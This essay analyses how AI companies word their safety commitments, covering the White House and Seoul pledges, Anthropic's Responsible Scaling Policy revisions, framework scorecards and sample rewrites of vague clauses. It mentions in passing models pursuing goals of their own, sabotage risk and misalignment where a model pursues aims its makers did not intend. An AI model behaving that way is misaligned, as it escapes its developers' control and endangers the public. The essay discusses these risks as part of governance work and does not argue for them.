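# Writing AI safety commitments so that a missed deadline is unambiguous

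## What AI safety commitments are and how a miss goes unseen

AI safety commitments are promises that companies make about how they will keep their AI models from causing serious harm. A company might promise to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or to stop training a model if its safeguards are not ready. A commitment states that a named party will do a stated thing by a date, after an event, or for as long as some condition holds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary. However, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that California has a law that builds on company promises and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

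After the deadline for an AI safety commitment passes, people outside the company often cannot tell whether it did what it promised, and sometimes people inside cannot either. Much of the trouble comes from how the company worded the commitment.

### From the White House to the safety frameworks

The White House obtained the first major set of promises in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to:

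- red-team their models, which means having people attack them in search of dangerous behaviour
- work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the files of learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
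- give priority to research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the scope changed between the first two rounds. In July 2023, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company some way behind the leaders would have had almost no obligations for its next model under the July wording, but substantial ones under the September wording.

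Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, centred on a series of AI safety levels loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would raise the risk of catastrophic misuse substantially above that from search engines and textbooks, or would show early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to have tighter security in place before it trained such a model, and stronger protection against misuse before it deployed one. It also promised to pause if its models improved faster than its safety measures. It left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

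An if-then commitment is a company's promise to take a stated protective step once a model reaches a stated capability. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers this duty.

Governments then took up the idea. Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three intended outcomes: companies manage the risks of their models, are accountable for doing so, and are suitably open about it with outsiders. The signatories reaffirmed the eight White House practices, in places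 nearly word for word. They also made a new promise, that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk was intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", the signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Some companies call it a responsible scaling policy, a preparedness framework or a frontier safety framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that introduced the concept in 2023, compared the twelve frameworks it found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All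 twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a provision for updates. Nine include capability thresholds, and eight include conditions under which the company would halt development of a model.

By December 2025 four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, but the number of frameworks has not grown since. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks and still counted twelve developers with one in September 2026. That count is slightly generous, because NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains more than catastrophe. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at three large developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (which had signed at Seoul as Zhipu.ai), and urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish one.

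### The parts of a commitment

Anyone grading a commitment needs to know who is bound by it, what they must do or produce, when it is due (or what event triggers it), what evidence would show that they did it, who judges that evidence, and what happens if they fail.

The Seoul promise to publish a framework does fairly well on this list. The signatories are named, and they must publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the French summit. The evidence is the framework itself. The text provides for no judge and no penalty, but the missing judge matters less than it might, since anyone can check whether a document exists. Somebody still has to decide whether a document that is mostly about insecure code and discriminatory outputs is focused on severe risks, and the signatories gave nobody that job.

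One line in the White House text reads "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It includes who must act but little else, so no evidence could show that a company had failed to meet it. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they tried to score the signatories. The commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers had to break them into thirty yes-or-no indicators of their own. They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence sufficient to show completion.

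### Four kinds of timing

Commitments also differ in when they come due, and this affects how anyone can grade them.

A dated commitment has a single due date, like the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework. It gets one verdict.

A recurring commitment needs a separate verdict each time it falls due. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to its board every quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy. A single verdict of "kept" covering three years could hide a missing report.

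A triggered commitment falls due only after some event, so whoever grades it has to know whether the event happened. If-then commitments belong here, and so do humbler duties. The White House signatories promised a report for every significant new public release within scope. A public release is easy to see, even if "significant" leaves some room for argument. Anthropic's promise to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold jump in "effective compute" is much harder to follow from outside. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had never improved, and Anthropic estimates it from internal measurements of how capable the model is. An outsider cannot tell when the fourfold jump came, and so cannot tell whether a test was due. (Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better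 tools. That at least puts part of the duty on a calendar.)

A standing commitment applies all the time. For example, the White House signatories promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. A company never finishes doing this and could fail on any day, so a reviewer can conclude at most that they saw no breach up to a certain date. Standing commitments also need a clear end. The White House signatories intended their promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but two reasonable people could disagree for years about whether that had happened.

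### Five verdicts

The deliverable is whatever must exist for a commitment to count as kept, such as a document, a test or a safeguard. The verdict is one of five recorded outcomes.

- Kept: the deliverable existed by the due date.
- Late: the deliverable exists, but it appeared after the due date.
- Missed: the due date passed and there was still no deliverable when someone recorded the verdict.
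- Withdrawn before it fell due: the company cancelled or replaced the commitment before the date arrived.
- Undetermined: the evidence does not settle which of the other four is right.

A missed commitment can become a late one if the company eventually delivers, so each verdict should be dated. For a standing commitment, "kept" means no breach so far and "missed" means a breach. Withdrawal needs its own category because a company that drops a promise in March has not missed a June deadline, but it has not delivered what it promised either.

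An undetermined result is worse than a clear miss for everyone who relies on the promise, though companies presumably fear a clear miss most. After a clear miss, a board can ask what went wrong, and may find that the reason was a good one. Customers and regulators can decide how much they care. When the result is undetermined, they have no established miss to ask about, and a company that did the work gets no more credit than one that didn't. If this happens often enough, companies have less incentive to do the work.

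It also undermines attempts to score companies. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator whenever they could not find public documents showing that it had done the thing. They acknowledge that a company may have met the commitment without publishing proof. Readers therefore cannot tell a miss from an undetermined result, because both are scored zero.

It can be unclear whether a company has met a commitment for four reasons. The wording may be too vague to test. The Seoul signatories, for example, agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in their text. Only the company may be able to see the relevant facts, and Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, argue that this information gap affects even senior managers, directors and employees who do not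 work on the framework. The company may also change the text before the due date. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Finally, nobody may be responsible for declaring a result. Wang and colleagues identify this as a design flaw of the White House commitments, for which no one set up a monitoring mechanism.

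Better drafting can deal with most of this, but some secrecy will remain for good reasons. A detailed public account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. The Seoul signatories therefore kept the right to withhold information where publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In such cases, a drafter can still name someone to review the private evidence and publish the verdict. The public then has to trust the reviewer, which is better than having no verdict. It seems realistic to aim for undetermined results that are rare and predictable from the text on the day the company signs it.

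### Kept, but too weak

A verdict settles whether a company did what it said it would do (compliance), not whether that was enough to make its models safe (adequacy). Homewood and colleagues treat compliance and adequacy as separate kinds of review, and a company can pass one and fail the other.

Anthropic could have kept its commitment to quarterly reports without fixing the problems they listed. The officer had to note explicitly any deficiencies in how the company was implementing its policy. If the officer delivered every report on time for two years and each one listed the same serious security hole, the company would have kept its reporting commitment throughout. Some other commitment would have to oblige it to close the hole. The Seoul deadline has the same limitation, since a company could publish a thin framework the day before the summit and still have kept its promise to publish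 one.

Thin frameworks already exist. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the content of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The best got 34%, the median was 18%, and the worst got 8%. Other criteria would produce other scores, and a company might reasonably object to some of these. Still, a company could fully follow the median framework and have less than a fifth of what these reviewers were looking for.

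Some faults matter on both counts. The Future of Life Institute complains that frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision authority. A threshold without a number may be too high to protect anyone, and it is harder to establish that a model has crossed it. Other faults matter on only one count. A testing report that comes out nine days late is a compliance failure that may have put nobody at risk. A promise to run one easy test before each release is simple to verify but provides almost no protection.

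The distinction matters most when a company has to answer for a failure. If it misses a deadline and replies that its models are safe anyway, that may well be true, but it answers the question about adequacy and doesn't change the fact that the company missed the deadline.

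## Deciding how firmly to commit and wording the duty

A drafter first decides how much the company will promise. In a binding commitment, the company states that it will do something and accepts that it has failed if it doesn't. In a public goal, it publishes an aim and promises to report on its progress, but does not promise to achieve the aim. In a statement of intent, it describes what it hopes or expects to do, without promising to do it or to report on it.

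Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, so a binding commitment in one lasts only until the company changes it. Until then, an outsider can hope for a clear verdict on whether the company has kept it. By contrast, a company that misses a public goal has broken nothing so long as it reports the miss, and it is hard to see how a company could break a statement of intent at all.

All three are legitimate. The trouble starts when a company writes one and its readers think they have another.

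### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic carried its 2023 promise to pause into later versions of its policy. By version 2.2, in May 2025, it described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures in place to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

Anthropic also set out what it would do if a model needed level 3 safeguards that the company could not supply at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker to build but gave the same assurance. If interim measures were not possible either, Anthropic would withdraw the model and offer customers a weaker one or, if the problem was security against theft, delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. It expected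 to need these harsher steps only rarely.

A footnote on page 13 made the promise on the first page depend on what competitors did. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic widened it in the second version. Someone who read only the first page would have thought the promise was unconditional.

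Anthropic removed the general promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and sorted what remained by firmness. The firm duties it kept include publishing a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. They also include maintaining or improving its level 3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Its plans for better safeguards went into a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose entries are "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The most demanding measures became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Williams and Freund note that these now include security strong enough to stop states from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as a requirement on itself.

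Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. In version 3.1, issued that April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it, but a company without a policy has the same freedom.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every leading developer does. If one pauses development to build safeguards while the rest continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

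Anthropic (2026) also reported that its quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer support a strong argument that a model was safe, but couldn't show that it was dangerous either, which left the company with a weak case for asking anyone else to act. It added that US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that some of the safeguards it had in mind for later models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

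### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argues that hard commitments made early had distorted the company's safety work. Nobody in 2023 knew enough to say which safeguards would be most important years later, so a firm promise could make staff spend time on the wrong ones. It could also bias the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or do something close to it, so there was a great deal of pressure to find that the model hadn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

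This is testimony from someone with a stake in the decision, but a notice from the same month fits it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. A sympathetic reader will see a company getting rid of a rule that was corrupting its judgement, and an unsympathetic one will see a company removing a tripwire just before reaching it. The public record fits both. (The stakes were lower than they sound. Crossing this particular threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway.)

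However, any consequence gives a company a reason to avoid the finding that triggers it. Version 3.0 has the same problem on a smaller scale, since Anthropic must submit a heavily redacted Risk Report to outside review if it concludes that a model the report covers is "highly capable". Karnofsky uses the argument from pressure to support removing the consequence, but it also supports having someone the consequence doesn't affect make the finding.

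Karnofsky's point about ignorance seems stronger when applied to safeguards nobody yet knows how to build. It has little force against a promise to publish a report every six months.

Some of the best evidence for firm commitments comes from Anthropic, which credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky agrees, and concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He is fairly optimistic that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews will provide enough motivation without the threat of a pause. He may be right, but Anthropic built those filters while the threat was still in its policy, so we can learn little from their success about how well goals work without it.

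Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. In their account, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind other developers. It could keep the promise and use the footnote when the time came, which would reward it for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow.

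That seems right, but Anthropic had more than three options. It could have replaced the broad promise with narrower ones, and Williams and Freund suggest some themselves. For example, it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals, or require its board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level. These promises depend much less on what competitors do, so the collective action problem is a poor reason to leave them out.

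Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the new reports. They have some reason to worry, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, so Anthropic's example evidently has some influence. It is also easier to delete a commitment than to set up a reporting programme.

Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is glad Anthropic admitted in advance that it would not keep its promise, but thinks it broke its word to people who had relied on that promise. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, who once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also cites Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Drake Thomas,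 an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that the early text and many staff statements made the policy sound far more ironclad than made sense.

Mowshowitz says it was better for Anthropic to announce the change to its pause promise now than to wait for the day it violated the promise, which might never come. His case doesn't depend on Anthropic having ignored a pause that was due. On that account, the verdict is that the promise was "withdrawn before it fell due", and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. The complaint still has force, though, because a promise to pause is valuable when people expect it to hold even if pausing becomes hard, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before finding out whether it would hold.

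Mowshowitz also argues that little now binds the company: "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". This goes too far, since anyone could notice if Anthropic stopped publishing Risk Reports. It is much closer to the truth about decisions to release a model. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz points out that the policy contains no gate that a model must pass before deployment. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, but presumably Anthropic decides whether Anthropic's argument is strong. (He has at least made a conditional promise of his own. If Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at an important cost to itself, he will say publicly that he was wrong.)

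This suggests that drafters should sort duties by what the company knows and controls. A company can bind itself to publish a report, staff a team or keep an existing safeguard running, because it controls whether it does these things. It doesn't know whether a research project will succeed, so a public goal is a better fit for that. If it will do something only when its competitors do, it should put that condition in the same sentence as the promise. It should also label each item with how firm it is, because Anthropic's employees seem to have had different ideas about how firm their policy was.

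### When precision is worth its cost

A company that decides to bind itself still has to choose how precisely to word its commitment. Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, specifies in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves someone else to decide that after the driver has acted.

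In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compares the effort that rules and standards require. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to investigate and decide everything beforehand. Standards take more work to use, because each person bound by one must figure out what it requires, and a judge must then do the same. People are also more likely to comply with a rule they can easily look up than with a standard whose content is decided later.

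How often the duty will come up therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a rule takes *R* hours to write and *r* hours to apply each time, while a standard takes *S* hours to write and *s* hours to apply. Over *n* uses, the rule is cheaper when

*n*(*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

Suppose a company spends 60 hours defining exactly what a quarterly safety report must contain, when it could have written "regular updates" in 5. If the definition saves 15 hours of argument each quarter, the company recovers the extra 55 hours by the fourth report. But if it spends 60 hours defining a safeguard that it may need only once, against a threat that does not exist yet, it could easily produce a detailed rule that is wrong.

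Rules also catch harmless behaviour and miss harmful behaviour that the author did not foresee, a drawback this sum leaves out. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of three-monthly tests three days late, and said the delay had allowed better testing. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The rule was clear enough for Anthropic to identify a three-day miss, but it may still have been a poor rule.

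Kaplow was writing about law, where a court eventually decides what "unreasonable" meant. Most safety frameworks have no equivalent. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would follow the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, so the company that wrote the standard would act on it and then decide what it had meant. The lack of an independent interpreter strengthens the case for rules beyond the cost comparison alone. If a drafter has to use a standard because nobody knows enough to write a rule, the text should at least name someone independent to apply it.

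### Actor, verb, object and waiver

"We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" is a good sentence. Anthropic is the actor, publishing is the act, and the object is a document whose contents Anthropic lists elsewhere in the policy. A few pages later comes a much worse one: "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review". It also begins with "we will", but Anthropic could keep it by holding a meeting. (In fairness, Anthropic explains that no well-established organisations do this kind of review and that it is treating the idea as an experiment.)

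So a drafter should also check the verb that follows "will". Publishing, commissioning, deleting, notifying and suspending leave evidence that a reviewer can look for, but striving, aiming, exploring and working toward something leave no particular evidence. For example, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" weakening its roadmap goals merely because it can't achieve them, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that it hadn't striven.

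The verb's object needs the same care. For its level 3 security standard, Anthropic required itself to "develop plans" to audit its security programme and to share the findings with management. Read literally, this requires only the plans, so a company could comply without ever carrying out an audit. A drafter who wants an audit should make the audit the object.

A commitment should name the company, so that outsiders know who has failed if the deadline is missed. It should also give the title of the officer responsible, so that insiders know whose job it was. A title is better than a person's name because people leave. "Management", "leadership" and "the appropriate teams" serve neither purpose well.

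Drafters often leave out who may waive the duty, perhaps because a waiver looks like a weakness. Without a waiver clause, a company in difficulty has to break the promise, amend the whole policy or reinterpret the duty, and the last is the most tempting. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires board approval for changes but leaves "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A good waiver clause names one person or body and requires the company to publish a written reason. It also makes clear whether the company withdrew a commitment or missed it, because a waiver counts as a withdrawal only if it is signed before the due date, and any later waiver just explains the miss.

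### How twelve companies word their duties

Stelling and colleagues looked at such wording across the industry when they scored the twelve frameworks. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, and drew their criteria from practice in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and published each score with the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

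A score of 0% meant that the company had not mentioned the matter, 50% that it had addressed it moderately with important gaps, and 100% that its approach was exemplary. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest, just ahead of OpenAI, which scored 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, and Cohere came last. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

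| Area | Median | Highest company | Best of peers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The combined figure is useful because it shows that, for most of these duties, some company has already written a firmer commitment. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can adapt practices from banks and nuclear operators. But 54% is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion also picks up scores that were too generous. No company has also shown that it could adopt all the best provisions at once.

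The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. The researchers scored documents, so a careless company with a good document can outscore a careful one that publishes little. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could set a capability threshold far too high and still earn credit. The scores also involve judgement, and other raters disagree. The study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which is awkward given G42's ranking. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, so the 34% does not describe version 3.0.

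Companies also lost points for writing "may" where they could have written "will", so the scores can't serve as independent proof that discretionary language is harmful. The quotations are better evidence.

Discretionary language lets a company choose not to act without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues found it in most companies' provisions on pausing. The highest score for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short was 50%, which only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI reached. G42 says it will seek outside experts' advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". If it never asked anyone, it could fully defend itself by saying it had never deemed it appropriate.

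Promises to "develop" safeguards cause a different problem. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models that reach its highest level of concern about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. For measures against this kind of loss of control, the median score was 6%. Some of this is unavoidable, since a company can't specify a safeguard that hasn't been invented. But it can still promise to publish its research findings by a given date, which an outsider could check.

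Stelling and colleagues don't claim that all this flexibility is bad. They suggest that it may suit a framework whose purpose is to help a company learn. It works much less well if regulators, customers and the public are supposed to hold the company to the text, and they conclude that current frameworks are better suited to learning. (They also found that xAI and Google DeepMind had made some commitments vaguer between versions.)

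### Promises that depend on competitors

A competitor clause makes a company's duty depend on what other developers do. Such clauses were common before version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues found that provisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed the companies to judge their safeguards against competitors' practices. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision for weighing how much risk its models add relative to competitors' models when deciding on deployment. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. On a literal reading, if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would uniquely enable the scenario.

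The argument for these clauses is again the collective action problem, while the argument against them is that each company's standard becomes part of every other's baseline, so if one company lowers its safeguards, the others may lower theirs without violating their frameworks.

There is also a practical difficulty, which matters more for grading. To know whether the duty applies, someone has to know how good a rival's private safeguards are. Anthropic promises in version 3.0 to delay development as needed in two cases:

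- It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection, as far as it can tell.

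If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic says nothing about delaying when it has a close competitor with weaker safety measures, the case he considers most likely. Even for the cases it does cover, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies. Outsiders will usually know even less, so they are likely to reach a verdict of "undetermined" almost every time.

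A drafter who needs a competitor clause can improve it by tying it to a public fact, such as whether a named rival has released a model or published a safety assessment. The company should also be required to announce when it relies on the clause. Version 3.0 handles this disclosure reasonably well. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must discuss the comparison in its Risk Report. If the comparison plays a major role, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body the company consults on policy changes.

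### Two sentences rewritten

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The sentence contains no actor, and "may" and "if deemed necessary" each give the company a way out, so it is doubly unbreakable. A testable version might be:

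> On 31 March and 30 September each year, Google DeepMind will publish a statement on every publicly available model that has a safety case. In it, Google DeepMind will list each change it has made to the safety case since its last statement, or explain why it has made none. Only the chief executive may postpone a statement, once and by no more than 30 days, by publishing a notice before the due date.

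If there is neither a statement nor a notice on 1 October, Google DeepMind has missed the commitment, and anyone can check this online. The company can no longer stay silent. It must do the paperwork even for a half-year when nothing happened, and it may have to disclose a change while it is still investigating the reason for it. It keeps complete control over what goes into the safety case, so it could publish "no changes" for years while its evidence went out of date. To prevent that, the drafter would have to specify which events oblige Google DeepMind to revise the argument, and this would restrict the company much more.

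The other sentence carries higher stakes. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A company with this sentence in its framework could conclude that its model was about to help kill thousands of people, leave it running and remain in full compliance. Elsewhere in the framework xAI gives a figure for the harm it has in mind from misuse, more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and a rewrite can borrow it:

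> xAI will cut off all outside access to a model within 12 hours after either the chief executive or the head of safety signs a finding that keeping it running would materially raise the risk of an event causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI will restore access only after both officers sign a finding that the danger has passed. Only the board may waive the shutdown, by a recorded vote within those 12 hours. xAI will publish every finding and waiver within 14 days. On the last day of each quarter, it will publish the number of findings signed.

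"Materially" is still vague, but the duty now depends on a signature, which has a time and a date. If xAI publishes a finding and the model stayed online for three days without a waiver, xAI broke its promise.

xAI gives up much more under this rewrite than Google DeepMind does under the other. After a finding, it can't choose a milder response, such as blocking the accounts involved or switching off one feature, unless the board votes in time. Customers who had nothing to do with the danger lose their service, possibly because of a false alarm. The chief executive alone can't overrule the head of safety. A company might reasonably want longer than 12 hours or the option of a partial shutdown, and it can write those terms into the commitment.

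No wording can make an officer sign. An officer who dreads the shutdown can decide that the risk isn't quite material, which is the same pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Letting either officer trigger the duty helps a little. The quarterly count also helps, because if the board later learns that staff warned of a serious danger in a quarter when xAI reported no findings, it will at least know whom to question.

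## Setting a deadline that can be seen to pass

Even a well-worded duty is hard to grade if nobody can tell when it was due. A drafter who wants everyone to agree that a deadline has passed should include five things:

- A calendar date. "By 30 September 2027" is better than "in the autumn" or "by the next summit".
- A clock start, if the date depends on an event. This is the event from which people count a period such as "within 30 days".
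- A deliverable with minimum contents, so that the company can't meet the deadline by publishing a placeholder.
- A place of publication, so that everyone looks on the same web page.
- A rule for silence, which settles the verdict if nothing has appeared by the due date. The simplest rule is that the company has missed the deadline, whatever its reasons.

The deadlines that AI companies have set themselves usually lack several of these.

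### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", without giving a date. The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, so the deadline could be either day. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, took it to be 10 February. People also get summit dates wrong. Both TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, put the Seoul summit in February 2024, three months before it happened.

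METR's December 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. On that count, they missed the deadline and still hadn't delivered a framework ten months later.

In its own count nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project had found that ten of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every component of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Meta was among the ten, although it is on METR's list. METR listed companies that had a framework, while the Midas Project checked what the frameworks contained. The signatories had agreed to eight numbered undertakings as well as the deadline, but never said whether a framework had to cover all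 eight to count.

General policies make the count even harder. IBM and Samsung had both published principles for ethical AI before Seoul, and either could have claimed that these were its framework. METR was right not to count them, because ethical principles don't include the thresholds for severe risks that the signatories had agreed to set.

xAI's draft is the most awkward case. xAI (2025) produced eight pages on severe risks, and the file bears the date 10 February. But the draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", and most of its thresholds were blanks with a suggestion beside them, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. If a draft counts, xAI kept the Seoul promise on the last possible day. If it doesn't, xAI was 191 days late, because its next framework is dated 20 August.

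A few more words in the Seoul text would have settled all of this:

> By 23:59 UTC on 9 February 2025, each signatory will publish a final safety framework on its own website and send the link to the UK government. The framework will apply to every model that the signatory then offers to the public, and will include at least one threshold for each severe risk it covers. On 10 February, the UK government will publish the links and name any signatory that has not sent one.

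xAI's draft would fail this test, and so would a page of ethical principles. The drawback is that some of the sixteen companies might have refused to sign, and governments like to announce a long list of names at a summit.

### xAI's three months

xAI also set itself a deadline in the draft: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." Three months from 10 February is 10 May. That day passed without any acknowledgement from xAI, and on 13 May Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that the company had missed a self-imposed deadline for a finalized framework.

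Most readers would understand the sentence that way, but xAI had promised less. It wrote "updated", which needn't mean final, and "plan to", which states only an intention.

It is also unclear when the three months began. xAI reissued the draft on 20 February 2025 with the same sentence in it, and three months from then is 20 May, a week after Wiggers reported the miss. It makes little sense to count this second draft as the promised "updated version", since xAI would hardly have repeated the promise in the document that fulfilled it. But the second draft, though nearly identical to the first, did add an exception that let Grok, xAI's model, answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find. A very literal reader could therefore argue that it was the updated version and that xAI kept its promise in ten days. A drafter should not leave room for that argument.

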